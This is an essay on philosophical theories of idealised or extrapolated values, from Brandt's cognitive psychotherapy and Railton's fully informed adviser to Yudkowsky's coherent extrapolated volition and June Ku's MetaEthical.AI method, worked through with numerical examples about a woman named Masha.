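In his 1979 book *A Theory of the Good and the Right*, the philosopher Richard Brandt proposes a test of desires that relies on learning, and calls it cognitive psychotherapy. Sennett describes and criticises the test in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*. It applies to things a person wants for their own sake, which she would still want if she ignored their consequences. She repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Nobody may reward or punish her, use their prestige to influence her, or use words such as "wrong". Brandt even rules out relaxation exercises, because he wants only facts and logic to affect the result. He calls a desire irrational if it would disappear under this treatment, and rational otherwise. He thinks that "rationally desired" can replace the word "good".

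For example, a woman who has hated dogs since one bit her might lose the aversion if she kept picturing how few dogs ever bite anyone. Her learning rule would cause the change, and the test only controls the rule's inputs. Yudkowsky's pill is not an allowed input, because it is not information.

The test is flawed because it measures how easily a desire can be changed. Brandt accepted that some desires learned very firmly in early childhood would resist any amount of information and therefore count as rational. Sennett objects that an alcoholic's craving would also count as rational if he keeps drinking after losing his job, family and friends, already appreciates all this, and still has the craving. He adds that facts have no effect on the desires of some severely psychotic people, so all of those desires would pass the test.

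Sennett suggests that sorting desires into three groups might be better. Desires that change under the treatment would be irrational, those that arise from it or grow stronger would be rational, and the rest would be neither. This removes the odd verdict about the alcoholic, but it probably puts Masha's love for her brother in the same group as the alcoholic's craving, because facts did not create the love or the craving and might not change them.

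Desires can also fail Brandt's test for bad reasons. A woman who loves swimming in the sea might stop enjoying it if she vividly pictured, every day, everything that fish do in the water. She would be right to refuse this treatment even though everything she pictured would be true. Her refusal would come from a standard about which facts are worth dwelling on, and Brandt's test does not include such a standard.

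### Standards a person already has

David Lewis and Michael Smith give such standards a larger role. The symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses theories that define value by how we would respond under suitable conditions. For Lewis, values are exactly the things people would tend to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a man who enjoys malicious gossip but wishes he didn't would want gossip without valuing it. Conditions are ideal, in his view, when we have imagined the thing as fully as we can.

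An AI that followed Lewis would help Masha imagine a devout life and a secular one in detail, then find out which desires she would like to have. Imagining can change a person in the same way as Brandt's treatment, so learning still plays a part, but her higher-order preferences determine what she values. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that Smith questioned this step. If desires are the source of value, and the wish to be rid of a desire is just another desire, it is hard to see why it should outrank a stronger one.

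Smith appeals to reason instead. On his theory, to judge something desirable is to believe that one would want it in a state that "eludes all forms of criticism from the point of view ...". The standards are those of good reasoning, such as consistency among one's desires, which anyone who deliberates is already trying to meet. The fully rational self advises the actual self, and its advice may differ from what it would do itself. In one of Smith's examples, a man has just lost badly at squash and is furious. If he were fully rational, he would shake his opponent's hand. But if he tries that in his present state, he may hit his opponent with his racket, so his fully rational self would advise him to leave the court.

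Smith hoped that fully rational people would all end up wanting the same things. They might not, and Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls this possibility a recurring problem for theories that define value by how "we" would respond, because such theories need to specify what follows if we respond differently from one another. The problem also arises within one life, if there are several perfected versions of Masha and they give different advice.

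### Advice for a thirsty traveller

Peter Railton's account lies between Brandt's and those of Lewis and Smith. In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and unlimited powers of thought and imagination. He calls the resulting person A+. A+'s desires for himself are no guide to what is good for A. For instance, A+ does not want any more information, since he already has all of it. Railton therefore asks what A+ would want to want if he found himself in A's position.

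Railton's example is Lonnie, who feels ill and homesick in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated but cannot tell from how he feels, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows all this and would want to want clear fluids. Railton also describes how Lonnie could come to want clear fluids unaided. If he happens to drink clear fizzy drinks on several trips and feels better each time, he will start to want them when he is ill.

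Knowledge may change A+'s desires in any way his psychology allows, as in Brandt's treatment, but A+ then judges which desires to have, as Lewis's idealised valuer does. Railton differs from all three in holding that the adviser's opinion does not make anything good. Facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and the adviser's opinion depends on those facts, just as a perfectly informed physicist's confidence that a sample of uranium will decay at a certain rate depends on the physical facts and does not create them.

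This would make an AI's task much simpler, because it could check whether Lonnie was dehydrated without simulating Lonnie-Plus. The shortcut works because Lonnie already wants to feel better and is mistaken only about how to do so. The AI could similarly find out that Masha would be less lonely in a religious community and would often have to pretend to believe things, but it could not measure in the same way how much loneliness should count against honesty. Railton allows that A+ might find several sets of wants equally appealing, in which case more than one life would be best for A.

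### Coherent extrapolated volition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, also begins with a person making a simple mistake. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says Fred's decision is for A but his "volition" is for B. He then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and asks what Fred's volition is on how to program a superintelligent AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Different possible future Freds would probably answer differently, and today's Fred might not recognise any of them.

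Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Yudkowsky's proposal for a first procedure, which he calls the initial dynamic, for working out from people's brains what they would want. His one-sentence description has several clauses, and the process that would change what people want is not the same in all of them.

| Clause | What it changes | What drives it |
|---|---|---|
| "Knew more" | The person learns facts, such as which box has the diamond | Learning |
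| "Thought faster" | The person has more time and brainpower | Learning |
| "Were more the people we wished we were" | Traits the person rejects become weaker | The person's standards, partly extrapolated |
| "Had grown up farther together" | The person develops for years in company | Learning |
| "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" | Only desires the person wants counted are counted | Present standards |
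| "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" | The procedure can rewrite or replace itself | Present standards at first, revised ones later |

The clause about growing up requires the AI to simulate how a person would develop. Yudkowsky does not want to extrapolate the person Fred would become alone in a padded cell, so the AI has to simulate the company of other people, including the social forces that make people nicer. This process might change Fred in ways that nobody, including Fred, had asked for. The clause about how we wish to be extrapolated counteracts this, because the AI must check whether Fred wants a given desire to be included at all before it works out what the extrapolated Fred wants.

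Yudkowsky's main example of the wish to be better uses both drivers. Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is dangerous. His brain shows that he simply hates Steve, that he believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes one day to become a being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope would grow stronger over the years, even after Fred stopped believing in beings of pure energy. It also predicts that he would be horrified by his plan if he felt less hatred, so it leaves the murder out of his volition. The direction came from Fred's present standard, but the AI used a forecast of his development to decide how much weight to give that standard.

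This works because Fred's standard and his development agree, but Masha's did not. As a devout girl, she would have asked the AI to leave out any desire to break the law, while growing up "farther together" with secular friends would have led her to keep that desire and drop the rule against it. Whether she stays devout therefore depends on whether the AI asks for her standards before or after letting her grow up. Yudkowsky would let the procedure revise itself until it needs no further revision by its own standards. But he says that different satisfactory starting procedures might lead to different self-consistent final versions, or might all lead to the same one.

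### How far to move

Yudkowsky offers three measures, which he calls ad hoc, of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. One is spread, or how unpredictable the result is. For example, Fred might have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on events nobody can forecast. Where humanity's future choices have a large spread, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide.

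Muddle is self-contradiction. If Fred would not want the banana once he had it, but would complain indignantly if he did not get it, no amount of forecasting will show what to give him. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* discusses a similar case, in which a person knows that she will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Learning more would not remove this conflict, because each future self can be perfectly clear about her preference.

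Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the result to the present person. It is short if she would readily agree once she heard the explanation, medium if she would need long education and argument before the result seemed obvious, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. Yudkowsky thinks a human friend should stop at short distance. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody else should claim to be acting on his behalf.

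A superintelligent AI could forecast further, and Yudkowsky accepts its distant forecasts more readily as grounds for forbidding an action than for requiring one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our remote future selves will value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we could not follow. That would be a poor reason to fill our lives with cheesecake now, but a fairly good reason to stop anybody from destroying all the cheesecakes. The rule is sensible where the forbidden act is irreversible, but it protects less well when doing nothing is also harmful, because a ban on destroying something can commit people to maintaining it for ever.

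If spread and muddle are too great, a young AI should put the question aside, call a programmer, or shut down safely rather than guess. Later in the same paper, Yudkowsky became less sure about fixing the rules on influence in advance, because fixed rules might make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' procedure with a better one.

### Why reflection may have no end

Let w be the weight a person gives to loyalty over impartiality. At 1 she cares only about loyalty, and at 0 only about impartiality. Argument A, perhaps about everything her family has done for her, moves w to 0.5w + 0.5. Argument B, perhaps about how much strangers suffer, moves it to 0.5w. Her w starts at 0.4.

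| Order | After the first argument | After the second |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| B, then A | 0.2 | 0.6 |

She has heard the same two arguments in both cases, but she ends up favouring impartiality in one and loyalty in the other. If she keeps hearing them alternately, her weight never settles on one value but approaches a cycle of 2/3 after every A and 1/3 after every B, since 0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 = 2/3 and 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. If a coin flip determines which argument comes next, her weight keeps moving between 0 and 1, as the mouse's estimate did when a coin flip determined whether it got cheese.

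What would guarantee a limit? One sufficient condition is that she repeats a single update T that brings any two starting weights closer together by at least a fixed proportion, so that

|T(w) − T(v)| ≤ c|w − v|, with c less than 1.

She then approaches the one weight that T leaves unchanged. Arguments A and B both meet this condition with c = 0.5, but A alone leads to 1 and B alone leads to 0. If she hears various arguments, she will still converge, whatever their order, provided that they all meet the condition with the same c and leave the same weight unchanged. In effect, they would have to be arguments for the same conclusion. Her reflection would also settle if the changes shrank fast enough for their total to be finite, but the order of the arguments could still determine where it settled.

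A defender of extrapolation can fairly object that the person in the example of A and B overrates whichever argument she heard last, because it always makes up half of her opinion. Suppose she instead averages her starting view of 0.4 with every argument she has heard, counting each hearing of A as 1 and each hearing of B as 0. After she hears both once, in either order, her view is (0.4 + 1 + 0) ÷ 3, or about 0.47. If she keeps hearing them alternately forever, her view approaches 0.5.

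This is an improvement, and someone who reflects well would presumably correct for the order in which she read things. But the rule does not guarantee a limit. If she hears A once, then B twice, then A four times, then B eight times, and so on, her average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The rule also assumes that each argument has a separate effect that can be added to the others, but one book often changes how a reader understands the next. And where she does converge, her long-run average depends only on the proportion of arguments on her reading list that favour loyalty.

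The last point is a problem for anyone who hopes that convergence would reveal a person's true values. If A and B work as first described, two women who hear the same arguments in the same order will come to agree wherever they start, as learners who share the same experiences do. They agree because almost nothing remains of the values each started with. For the end point to depend on the individual, updates must preserve some differences between people, and such updates may leave one person with several possible end points.

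In Dutch surveys, older people's values were more stable than younger people's, which suggests that changes in a person's values get smaller with age. This makes it more likely that a person's reflection would settle, though some older people's values may be stable only because they have stopped considering new arguments.

CEV must also combine the values of many people. The online essay *CEV* argues that agreement gets harder the further the AI extrapolates each person. A commenter replied that it would be better to find humanity's common volition first and then extrapolate it. In the loyalty example, the order makes no difference as long as everyone hears the same arguments and responds in the same way, because averaging two people's weights and then applying A gives the same result as applying A to each and then averaging. The order matters when people respond differently, as they do in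 life. Combining first may then produce an average person who is persuaded by arguments that none of the actual people would have accepted.

### Whether an adviser could know every life

The philosopher David Velleman objected to Brandt that the same facts can be represented in many ways. A surgeon can tell a patient that nine people in ten survive an operation or that one in ten dies, and can show her a graph or introduce her to a widower. Each of these is accurate, but each may leave her wanting something different, so no single set of desires would survive exposure to the facts. Showing her every version would not help if the result depended on the order, so someone has to choose which versions to trust. If she chooses, the AI is relying on her standards as well as on how she learns.

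Two other philosophers, David Sobel and Connie Rosati, doubted that a fully informed adviser is possible. *Against utilitarianism*, by gwern, reconstructs Sobel's 1994 argument. An adviser who has not lived the possible lives will miss whatever only experience can reveal. If it lives them one after another and remembers them all, its memories will keep it from experiencing some lives as the people living them do. Someone who remembers fifty secular lives, for example, cannot find out what devotion is like for a girl who has never doubted. If the adviser instead forgets each life before starting the next, it will judge them from different points of view. Those judgements may conflict, and nobody has said how to combine them.

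Rosati's argument, which Norlin (1995) reviews, concerns the adviser's personality. Tasting liquorice ice cream does not change which flavours a person likes, so she can also taste peach and compare the two. But choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of determined obtuseness also means choosing which sensibilities to develop. To appreciate either life fully, she would already have to be a certain kind of person. An adviser who could appreciate both would have to change character so completely that it had no personality of its own with which to prefer one.

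Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an adviser is hard to imagine. He adds that both her arguments are against requiring full information, and that a theory could require less, such as everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Gwern objects that Sobel's argument requires an adviser that never makes mistakes. Someone following any moral theory could go wrong in some cases, so this requirement would rule out every moral theory. One commenter on gwern's essay accepted that some lives are incomparable. If some informed versions of a person recommended one life and others recommended another, neither life would be better for her.

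These replies are good enough for most decisions. An AI that helps Masha choose between two jobs does not need to know what it is like to be every person she could become. The replies help less when she is choosing between devotion and atheism. What she can know depends on which of the two she has lived, and an adviser with limited information about both is likely to favour whichever one shaped it.

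Rosati's other objection is that even if a perfect adviser existed, the actual person might have no reason to listen. For example, a woman may hurt her friends by freely pointing out their faults. Her adviser has to feel for the friends to understand how this hurts them. If the woman lacks that sympathy, the adviser's wishes may mean no more to her than a chocolate-lover's order means to someone who hates chocolate. Beaulieu (1997) replies that a person's ideals are part of what motivates her. If the woman would like to be kinder, her adviser's sympathy connects with something she already cares about. If she has no such ideal, Beaulieu's reply doesn't show that she has a reason to listen.

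The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this worry to an extreme by imagining a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, since complete information would not fit into a human head. This being wants to fill the world with tiny flowing mirrors that compute something for which humans have no concept. Carlsmith could create that world or one full of happy puppies, and the being tells him that the puppies would be a terrible mistake. The being developed from him, and he would agree with it if he went through the same process. He can't tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong along the way, and he doubts that there is always an answer.

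### What the correction is for

David Enoch thinks that extrapolation needs further defence even if we accept that Lonnie's craving is a mistake. He compares it to looking at a watch. We charge the battery because we want the reading to match the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the reading determined the time, there would be nothing to correct. Similarly, if a person's desires make things good for her, as Brandt and Lewis believe, it is unclear why she should improve them before consulting them. Anyone who wants them improved seems to assume that there is a truth about value that her desires might fail to match.

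Sobel answers that a person needs information for her desire to be about the real option. Suppose a woman desperately wants to marry her school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be miserable. The marriage she wants is not one she can have. Similarly, someone testing which ice cream a person likes best will have her clean her palate between flavours and make sure she is equally hungry for each, so that she responds to the ice cream rather than to the taste of toothpaste. The tester doesn't need to think that one flavour is objectively best.

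This convincingly defends correcting Fred's choice of box, but it covers less of CEV than it may seem to. Learning what a marriage would be like changes someone's picture of the options, while becoming kinder or growing up for a hundred simulated years also changes the person who responds to them. Carlsmith similarly thinks that the appeal of idealised values rests partly on easy cases in which someone has a goal and is wrong about how to reach it. Most people's goals conflict, and they want to find out through reflection which to give up.

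Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing the procedure that is supposed to do this. One is for the AI to use a procedure that does not depend on the person's attitudes, such as full information. But he imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or bad logic and regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would convert her too may call it brainwashing, although after reading it she would say it had opened her eyes. Facts alone do not decide whether her reflection should include the book.

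The AI could instead use whatever procedure she favours now. That excludes the egoist novel if she distrusts it, but it treats her opinion about how to reflect as the one opinion that cannot be mistaken. Some people favour procedures that would lock in a false belief at the start, and many are torn about how to reflect as well as what to value.

The remaining possibility is to use the procedure she would favour after reflecting properly, but this is circular. Her approval of the procedure once it is complete is too weak a test. If an AI brainwashed her into caring only about paperclips, she would approve of the brainwashing because it had led her to paperclips. The last clause of CEV is open to this objection unless its starting procedure is already fairly good. Yudkowsky accepts this, writing that the first procedure has to be satisfactory before it can be trusted to find a better one.

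Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are advisers with no authority of their own. A friend of his was distressed to think that his idealised self might turn out like Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend can refuse to follow that self. On this account, a person partly creates her values by choosing, and predicting her choice can't replace making it. That would seriously limit value extraction, since an AI can predict that Masha will choose a secular life without giving her a reason to choose it.

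### Stopping early and keeping several end points

The best replies to these objections give up the idea of a single final self. One is to stop reflection early. An AI could correct Masha's factual errors, let her sleep on it, and go no further than she would readily accept after an explanation. It would avoid galaxy-sized advisers and ask only for the kind of information that Sobel's defence justifies.

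But a stopping rule has to work whenever it is applied. At fifteen, Masha would not have readily agreed to give up the law, so an AI that looked only a short way ahead would have helped her stay devout. Yudkowsky wanted to look further ahead because of moral mistakes like slavery. His rule keeps some of the benefit of doing so by letting distant selves forbid things more easily than they can require them. For example, a later Masha could object to an irreversible vow but could not push her younger self out of her religion.

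An AI could also keep a range of end points and act only where they agree. Suppose that Masha's brother would gain b from some help and a stranger would gain s, and that she favours her brother whenever wb is greater than (1 − w)s. If her reflection could leave w anywhere from 1/3 to 2/3, all the end points agree when one of the two would gain more than twice as much as the other, and they favour the one who would gain more. Otherwise they disagree, and the AI can leave the decision to Masha. Carlsmith accepts something like this. He expects his idealised selves to differ about a great deal, but hardly any of them would want to spend his money on eating bricks or torturing cats, and that is enough to show that doing so would be wrong for him.

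How useful the range is depends on which courses of reflection the AI admits. If coin tosses set the order of the arguments, w can end up almost anywhere between 0 and 1, and the end points give the same answer for almost no choice between Masha's brother and a stranger. To narrow the range, the AI must exclude some of those courses, and it can do so only by her present standards or somebody else's. Leaving the disputed cases to Masha also fails when she cannot answer, as in an emergency, or when waiting itself favours the stranger. An AI that had to act would need a way to combine the end points, such as the weights that June Ku's formal method gives to a person's possible continuations.

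## June Ku's formal method for deriving values from a brain

June Ku, who came to the subject from academic philosophy and programming, set out her method in 2019 as a program called MetaEthical.AI. It defines a goal for an AI in terms of what people would value if they revised their values well by their own standards. No existing computer could run it. Her introduction, *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world and of the adult brains in it. Ku calls the result "AIXI for Friendliness", after AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideally intelligent agent that is also impossible to build. A real AI would have to approximate her ideal, perhaps from people's behaviour, but Ku thinks it should have an accurate concept of what it is approximating.

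Ku's aim resembles that of coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes extrapolating our current decision-making process using only arguments that are not "hacking my brain". To turn that into a program, Ku had to define what decision-making process a brain has and what would count as hacking it.

### From neurons to beliefs and preferences

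The program starts with a causal Markov model of each brain. In a Markov model, the next state depends only on the present state and whatever comes in from outside. If b is the complete state of Masha's brain, we can write

b(t+1) = B(b(t), input)

Here b includes her synapses (θ) and her passing neural activity (a), so B covers her learning as well as her decisions. Ku imagines an oracle that supplies the model, though she thinks whole brain emulations, which are detailed simulations of particular brains, would probably do.

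B describes neurons but not wants, so the AI looks for a decision algorithm, D, that describes the same brain in terms of probabilities and preferences. In *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, Ku selects the algorithm that best satisfies several conditions.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Implementation | A mapping from brain states to decision states that preserves what happens next |
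| Compression | A much shorter description than the brain's full causal workings |
| Coherence | Beliefs that obey the laws of probability |
| Instrumental rationality | Choices that serve the person's preferences, including her higher-order ones |
| Ambition | An explanation of as much of the brain as possible |

The implementation condition compares two routes from a brain state to a decision. The AI can let the brain run and then translate the result into beliefs and preferences, or it can translate first and then let the decision algorithm run. Both routes must arrive at the same place. If f is the translation, and the sensory input is the same on both sides,

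f(B(b)) = D(f(b))

Suppose the mouse's brain values the sound at 0.75 and the cheese arrives. If the AI lets the brain run first, the synapses change and the translation is "the sound is worth 0.875". If it translates first, it gets "the sound is worth 0.75, and the cheese has arrived", and D has to turn that into 0.875. A D that cannot learn would leave the value at 0.75, and the two results would differ.

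The compression condition is the only part of the program that Ku knows to be uncomputable. It uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and no algorithm can calculate that length in general. Ku would substitute a finite approximation. She believes the rest is computable, though it would take "super-duper exponentially exponential" time. In 2019 she had automated tests for about 42% of the program's procedures, mostly the easier ones, and expected the untested parts to contain many minor bugs.

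The conditions can conflict. The man looking for a flat chose B over A, C over B and A over C, and no ranking makes all three choices rational. The ranking A, C, B fits two of the choices and makes choosing B over A a mistake. The rankings C, B, A and B, A, C also fit two choices each, but each makes a different choice the mistake. An algorithm that contained his actual rule of thumb would match his brain better but would do worse on instrumental rationality. His values therefore depend on how much weight each condition gets.

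Once the AI has the structure of a person's beliefs and preferences, it has to work out what they are about. Ku begins with sense data that refer only to their own occurrence and builds everything else from logical and causal combinations of them. A thought about a fire, for example, might be a thought about whatever is causing this warmth and that orange light.

A commenter on Ku's 2021 post *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* doubted that a brain contains enough information to determine what a person values. We cannot tell a thermostat's goal without knowing whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Similarly, a superintelligence that first met a human with an electrode in his brain might conclude that people value pleasant brain states, while one that first met hunter-gatherers might conclude that people value nutritious food. Ku replied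 that a person's thoughts refer to things in the outside world if that hypothesis explains the workings of her brain better than the hypothesis that they refer only to sensations.

The commenter then asked for whom this explanation would be better. A being that could predict every particle in a brain would not need to attribute any wants to it. Ku's program partly addresses this, because the conditions are written into it and even a perfect predictor would have to apply them. But then the conditions help determine what a person values, and she may not share them. The commenter would have preferred to tell the AI to model people by their own standards for attributing beliefs and wants.

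### Running the person forward

A decision algorithm read from Masha's brain today includes her present wants, but Ku does not want an AI simply to serve those. Ku has written elsewhere that many people hope an AI will optimise for an idealised version of human values. In her method, a person's values are idealised by that person's own standards. The decision algorithm has a higher-order utility function, which ranks decisions about what to value and how to decide. Masha's wish to stop dividing the menu into meat and dairy is part of that function.

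Ku first tried to extract these higher-order criteria from the brain and operate on them directly. If Masha's criteria were a clear list, an AI could work out which values best satisfied it without simulating any of her future. Ku gave up this approach because she came to think that the brain is too messy, and that the AI can only simulate many continuations of a person and aggregate them. She does not say how the brain is messy, but a likely example is Masha's wish to hold whatever view the best arguments would lead her to. An AI could not satisfy that wish without simulating her response to the arguments.

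Simulating Masha creates a new problem, because the AI has to place her in particular circumstances, and those will influence her in ways unrelated to her criteria. After enough such influences, the AI would in effect be consulting a different person. Ku therefore added a measure called agential identity, by analogy with personal identity. It is high when a continuation's values have changed only in ways that flow from satisfying the person's higher-order criteria, and low when other causes have changed them. Ku calls these other changes distortions, and gives noise, biases and "mere associations" as examples.

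In the final specification, the AI simulates all possible continuations of Masha and combines their utility functions. It gives more weight to continuations that are more likely, have high agential identity, or made better decisions about values by her criteria. Some of these steps use Masha's current state, while others simulate how she could develop.

| Step | Which Masha it uses |
|---|---|
| Model the brain | Her present state, with the laws that take any state to the next |
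| Attribute a decision algorithm | Her present brain, through its responses to all possible inputs |
| Simulate continuations | Many possible future Mashas |
| Weight the continuations | Future Mashas, judged by their fit with her criteria and their continuity with her |
| Combine the utility functions | Future Mashas only |

The second step covers more than how a person decides now if "all possible inputs" includes long sequences of inputs, as Ku more or less agreed when a reader asked. The person's responses then include those she would give after learning from the earlier part of a sequence, so the AI considers how she learns even though no time passes in her actual life.

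In 2021 Ku contrasted her method with one that the AI researcher Paul Christiano had proposed in 2012, which extrapolates by simulating a whole person. She objected that the simulation would include the person's biases along with their moral reasoning, and that the person might stagnate, go subtly insane in strange surroundings, or gradually turn into someone else. She argued that it would be cleaner to understand the process of moral reasoning precisely and extrapolate from that alone. But that alternative is close to the direct approach she had given up two years earlier. Her own continuations are also simulations of a messy brain, and they run the same risks. The main difference is that her program is supposed to detect the damage and give less weight to the continuations that suffer it, so her method relies heavily on the program's ability to measure agential identity.

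### Three continuations of one person

Suppose Masha has some savings to give away or spend, and only three possible continuations. In one, she spends a year studying arguments about what people owe to each other, and ends up wanting to help strangers most. In another, she becomes addicted to painkillers after an injury. She wants the pills above all, and ranks her brother last because he keeps hiding them. In the third, she gets older, spends most weekends with her brother's family, and grows very fond of his children.

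Ku's summary lists the three factors but gives no formula for combining them. I multiply them here as a simplification, though her code may combine them differently. With invented scores between 0 and 1, this gives the following shares.

| Continuation | Ranking, best first | Higher-order fit | Agential identity | Likelihood | Product | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of study | Strangers, brother, pills | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.10 | 0.0720 | 25% |
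| Addiction | Pills, strangers, brother | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.2% |
| Ordinary ageing | Brother, strangers, pills | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.2125 | 75% |

Ku uses a social welfare function, a rule for combining several people's preferences into one, and compares it to finding a centre of gravity. One simple rule is a weighted vote on each pair of options. Masha's brother beats strangers by about 75% to 25%, and both beat the pills by a huge margin, so the AI should help her brother. In the full method, the AI would translate Masha's preferences into the events in the world they refer to, then combine them with everybody else's in a similar way.

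The addiction has almost no influence here because the AI multiplies the three scores, so one low score makes the whole product low. If the AI added them instead, study would have a share of 46%, addiction 6% and ageing 47%. Strangers would then beat the brother by 53% to 47%, and the addicted Masha's resentment would have decided the result. Multiplication therefore looks much better, but a small error in a low score can change a continuation's weight several-fold.

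The example also shows why agential identity must be separate from higher-order fit. Addicts sometimes come to approve of their addiction. If the AI judged the addicted Masha by the criteria she would have as an addict, her fit might rise from 0.1 to 0.9. Her agential identity would still be 0.1, because drugs, rather than her earlier criteria, had changed her standards. Her share would therefore be less than 2%.

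Including likelihood is a bigger problem. Without it, study would have 73% of the weight and the money would go to strangers. But there is a good reason to include it. Ageing can happen in many slightly different ways, and if the AI ignored likelihood, listing ten of them would give ageing ten times the weight. When likelihood is included, the likelihoods of the ten versions add up to 0.85, so their total weight stays the same.

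But suppose a scholarship raises Masha's chance of a year's study from 10% to 30% and lowers her chance of ordinary ageing to 65%. The products become 0.216 and about 0.163, so strangers come first, although nothing in her brain has changed. By this calculation, two women with identical brains would have different values if only one of them could afford to study. That is an odd result for a method of deriving values from a brain, and it brings back much of the view that an AI should serve whatever a person is going to want.

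A commenter on the 2019 summary found another gap. Masha's final ranking puts her brother first, strangers second and pills last, but we can't tell from it whether she would prefer guaranteed help for strangers to a coin toss between her brother and the pills. Almost every real decision involves such risks. Ku called this a "nice catch" and said she would probably have to make the utility functions rank lotteries as well as outcomes. The same commenter noted that the compromise depends on how the AI divides up outcomes. The rankings from study and ageing disagree about one pair of options, but if we list "strangers" as two charities, they disagree about two pairs, so the distance between them grows. Ku replied that her initial version takes that division as given.

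### Learning by association

The score of 0.5 for the agential identity of ordinary ageing hides the method's central difficulty. Masha comes to love her brother's children without ever deciding to. She has dinner with them, they are pleased to see her, and after some years she would do almost anything for them. Reinforcement works largely by forming such associations, and Ku lists mere associations among the distortions.

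Ku defines distortions as changes in value "not governed by satisfying higher-order decision criteria". On a strict reading, Masha's criteria have to cause the change. Coming to love children then counts as a distortion even if it delights her, and so does almost every taste, friendship and attachment people acquire without planning to. On a more permissive reading, her criteria only have to allow the change. She doesn't object to becoming fond of children, so her love isn't a distortion, but neither is any harmless effect of advertising that she has never thought about.

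The choice of reading can decide who gets the money. If the strict reading lowers the agential identity of ageing to 0.1, its product falls to 0.0425 and the money goes to strangers. If the permissive reading raises it to 0.9, the product is 0.3825 and the money goes to the brother by a wide margin. Ku writes of changes that "flow out of" satisfying the criteria, which fits the strict reading better. But most people would find the strict reading's results hard to accept, because a year in a library would count as a better guide to Masha's values than twenty years with her family.

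Ku could reply that people have criteria broad enough to govern ordinary learning. Many of us think that the way to find out whether we like coffee is to drink it, and that we ought to come to love people by spending time with them. If Masha holds such a standard, even implicitly, her affection develops in a way that satisfies it. This reply is consistent with Ku's later remark, in 2021, that conscious desires and first-order views do not matter much unless the standards we implicitly appeal to when we reflect endorse them. The reply is probably right about love and coffee, but it works less well for the many small preferences about which a person has no standard, such as liking one side of the street.

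Ordinary learning might also survive because of how the AI describes it. None of Ku's published conditions mentions plasticity. The implementation condition favours an algorithm that includes learning, as the mouse example showed, and so does ambition. But an algorithm can include the same learning in two ways. When Masha comes to like coffee, D could record that she has learned that coffee gives her pleasure, while her desire for pleasure stays the same. Her values have then not changed, so there is nothing to call a distortion. Or D could record that she has come to value coffee itself, in which case her values have changed by association.

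It is natural to describe the coffee case in terms of belief, and the coherence condition may favour that description, because a rational believer learns facts from evidence. Describing every case this way would protect ordinary learning, but it would turn Masha's love for the children into a belief that their company is pleasant, and she would value them only as a means. If we reject that description for the children, her coming to love them is a change of value again and has to satisfy her criteria. If D leaves out this kind of learning, it does worse on ambition, and the change becomes one more outside influence on her.

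### Starting with adults

The filter applies only to changes that happen after the simulation begins. Associations a person has already formed are part of the brain that the AI reads. If Masha grew fond of her first nephew in March, an AI that scanned her in April would find the fondness among her present values. An AI that scanned her in February could find it only in some of her simulated continuations, as a possible distortion. The love might meet her implicit standards in both cases, but if those standards don't cover it, how the AI treats it depends on the date of the scan.

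Ku's choice of adult brains makes this problem smaller, because adults have already learned most of what they care about. It also avoids a worse problem with newborns, who have no criteria for revising their values. On the strict reading, everything a newborn went on to learn would be a distortion. As adults, Masha and her twin begin the simulation with different attachments and criteria, so the method can distinguish them, which the learning rule alone could not do.

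The drawback is that the method takes the results of upbringing as given. If Masha learned from secular friends to dislike her habit of sorting meals, that dislike is now one of the criteria for what counts as a distortion, even though the same kind of influence would itself count as a distortion if it happened next year. The date of the scan matters here too, because Masha has different criteria when she is devout than when she is secular. The calculation leaves out children's brains, so what children want affects the AI's goal only as far as adults care about it.

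### Bias or taste

A commenter on Ku's summary asked how she could tell a distortion from a real value, since "one person's bias may be another person's taste". If a man prefers the music he heard at sixteen, a psychologist might call this a bias towards the familiar, but he may just like the music. The commenter also wondered whether some higher-order criteria might themselves be distortions.

Ku answered that noise and bias are not part of her definition, though she expects it to cover them. The test is whether the person's own criteria governed the change, so the psychologist's opinion of the man's taste is irrelevant. She also does not treat a higher-order criterion as a distortion, even if the person ends up rejecting it. She compares it to a reason that counts at first sight but that other reasons overrule. We can judge whether a criterion is rational only by applying another of the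 person's criteria, or the same one if it applies to itself.

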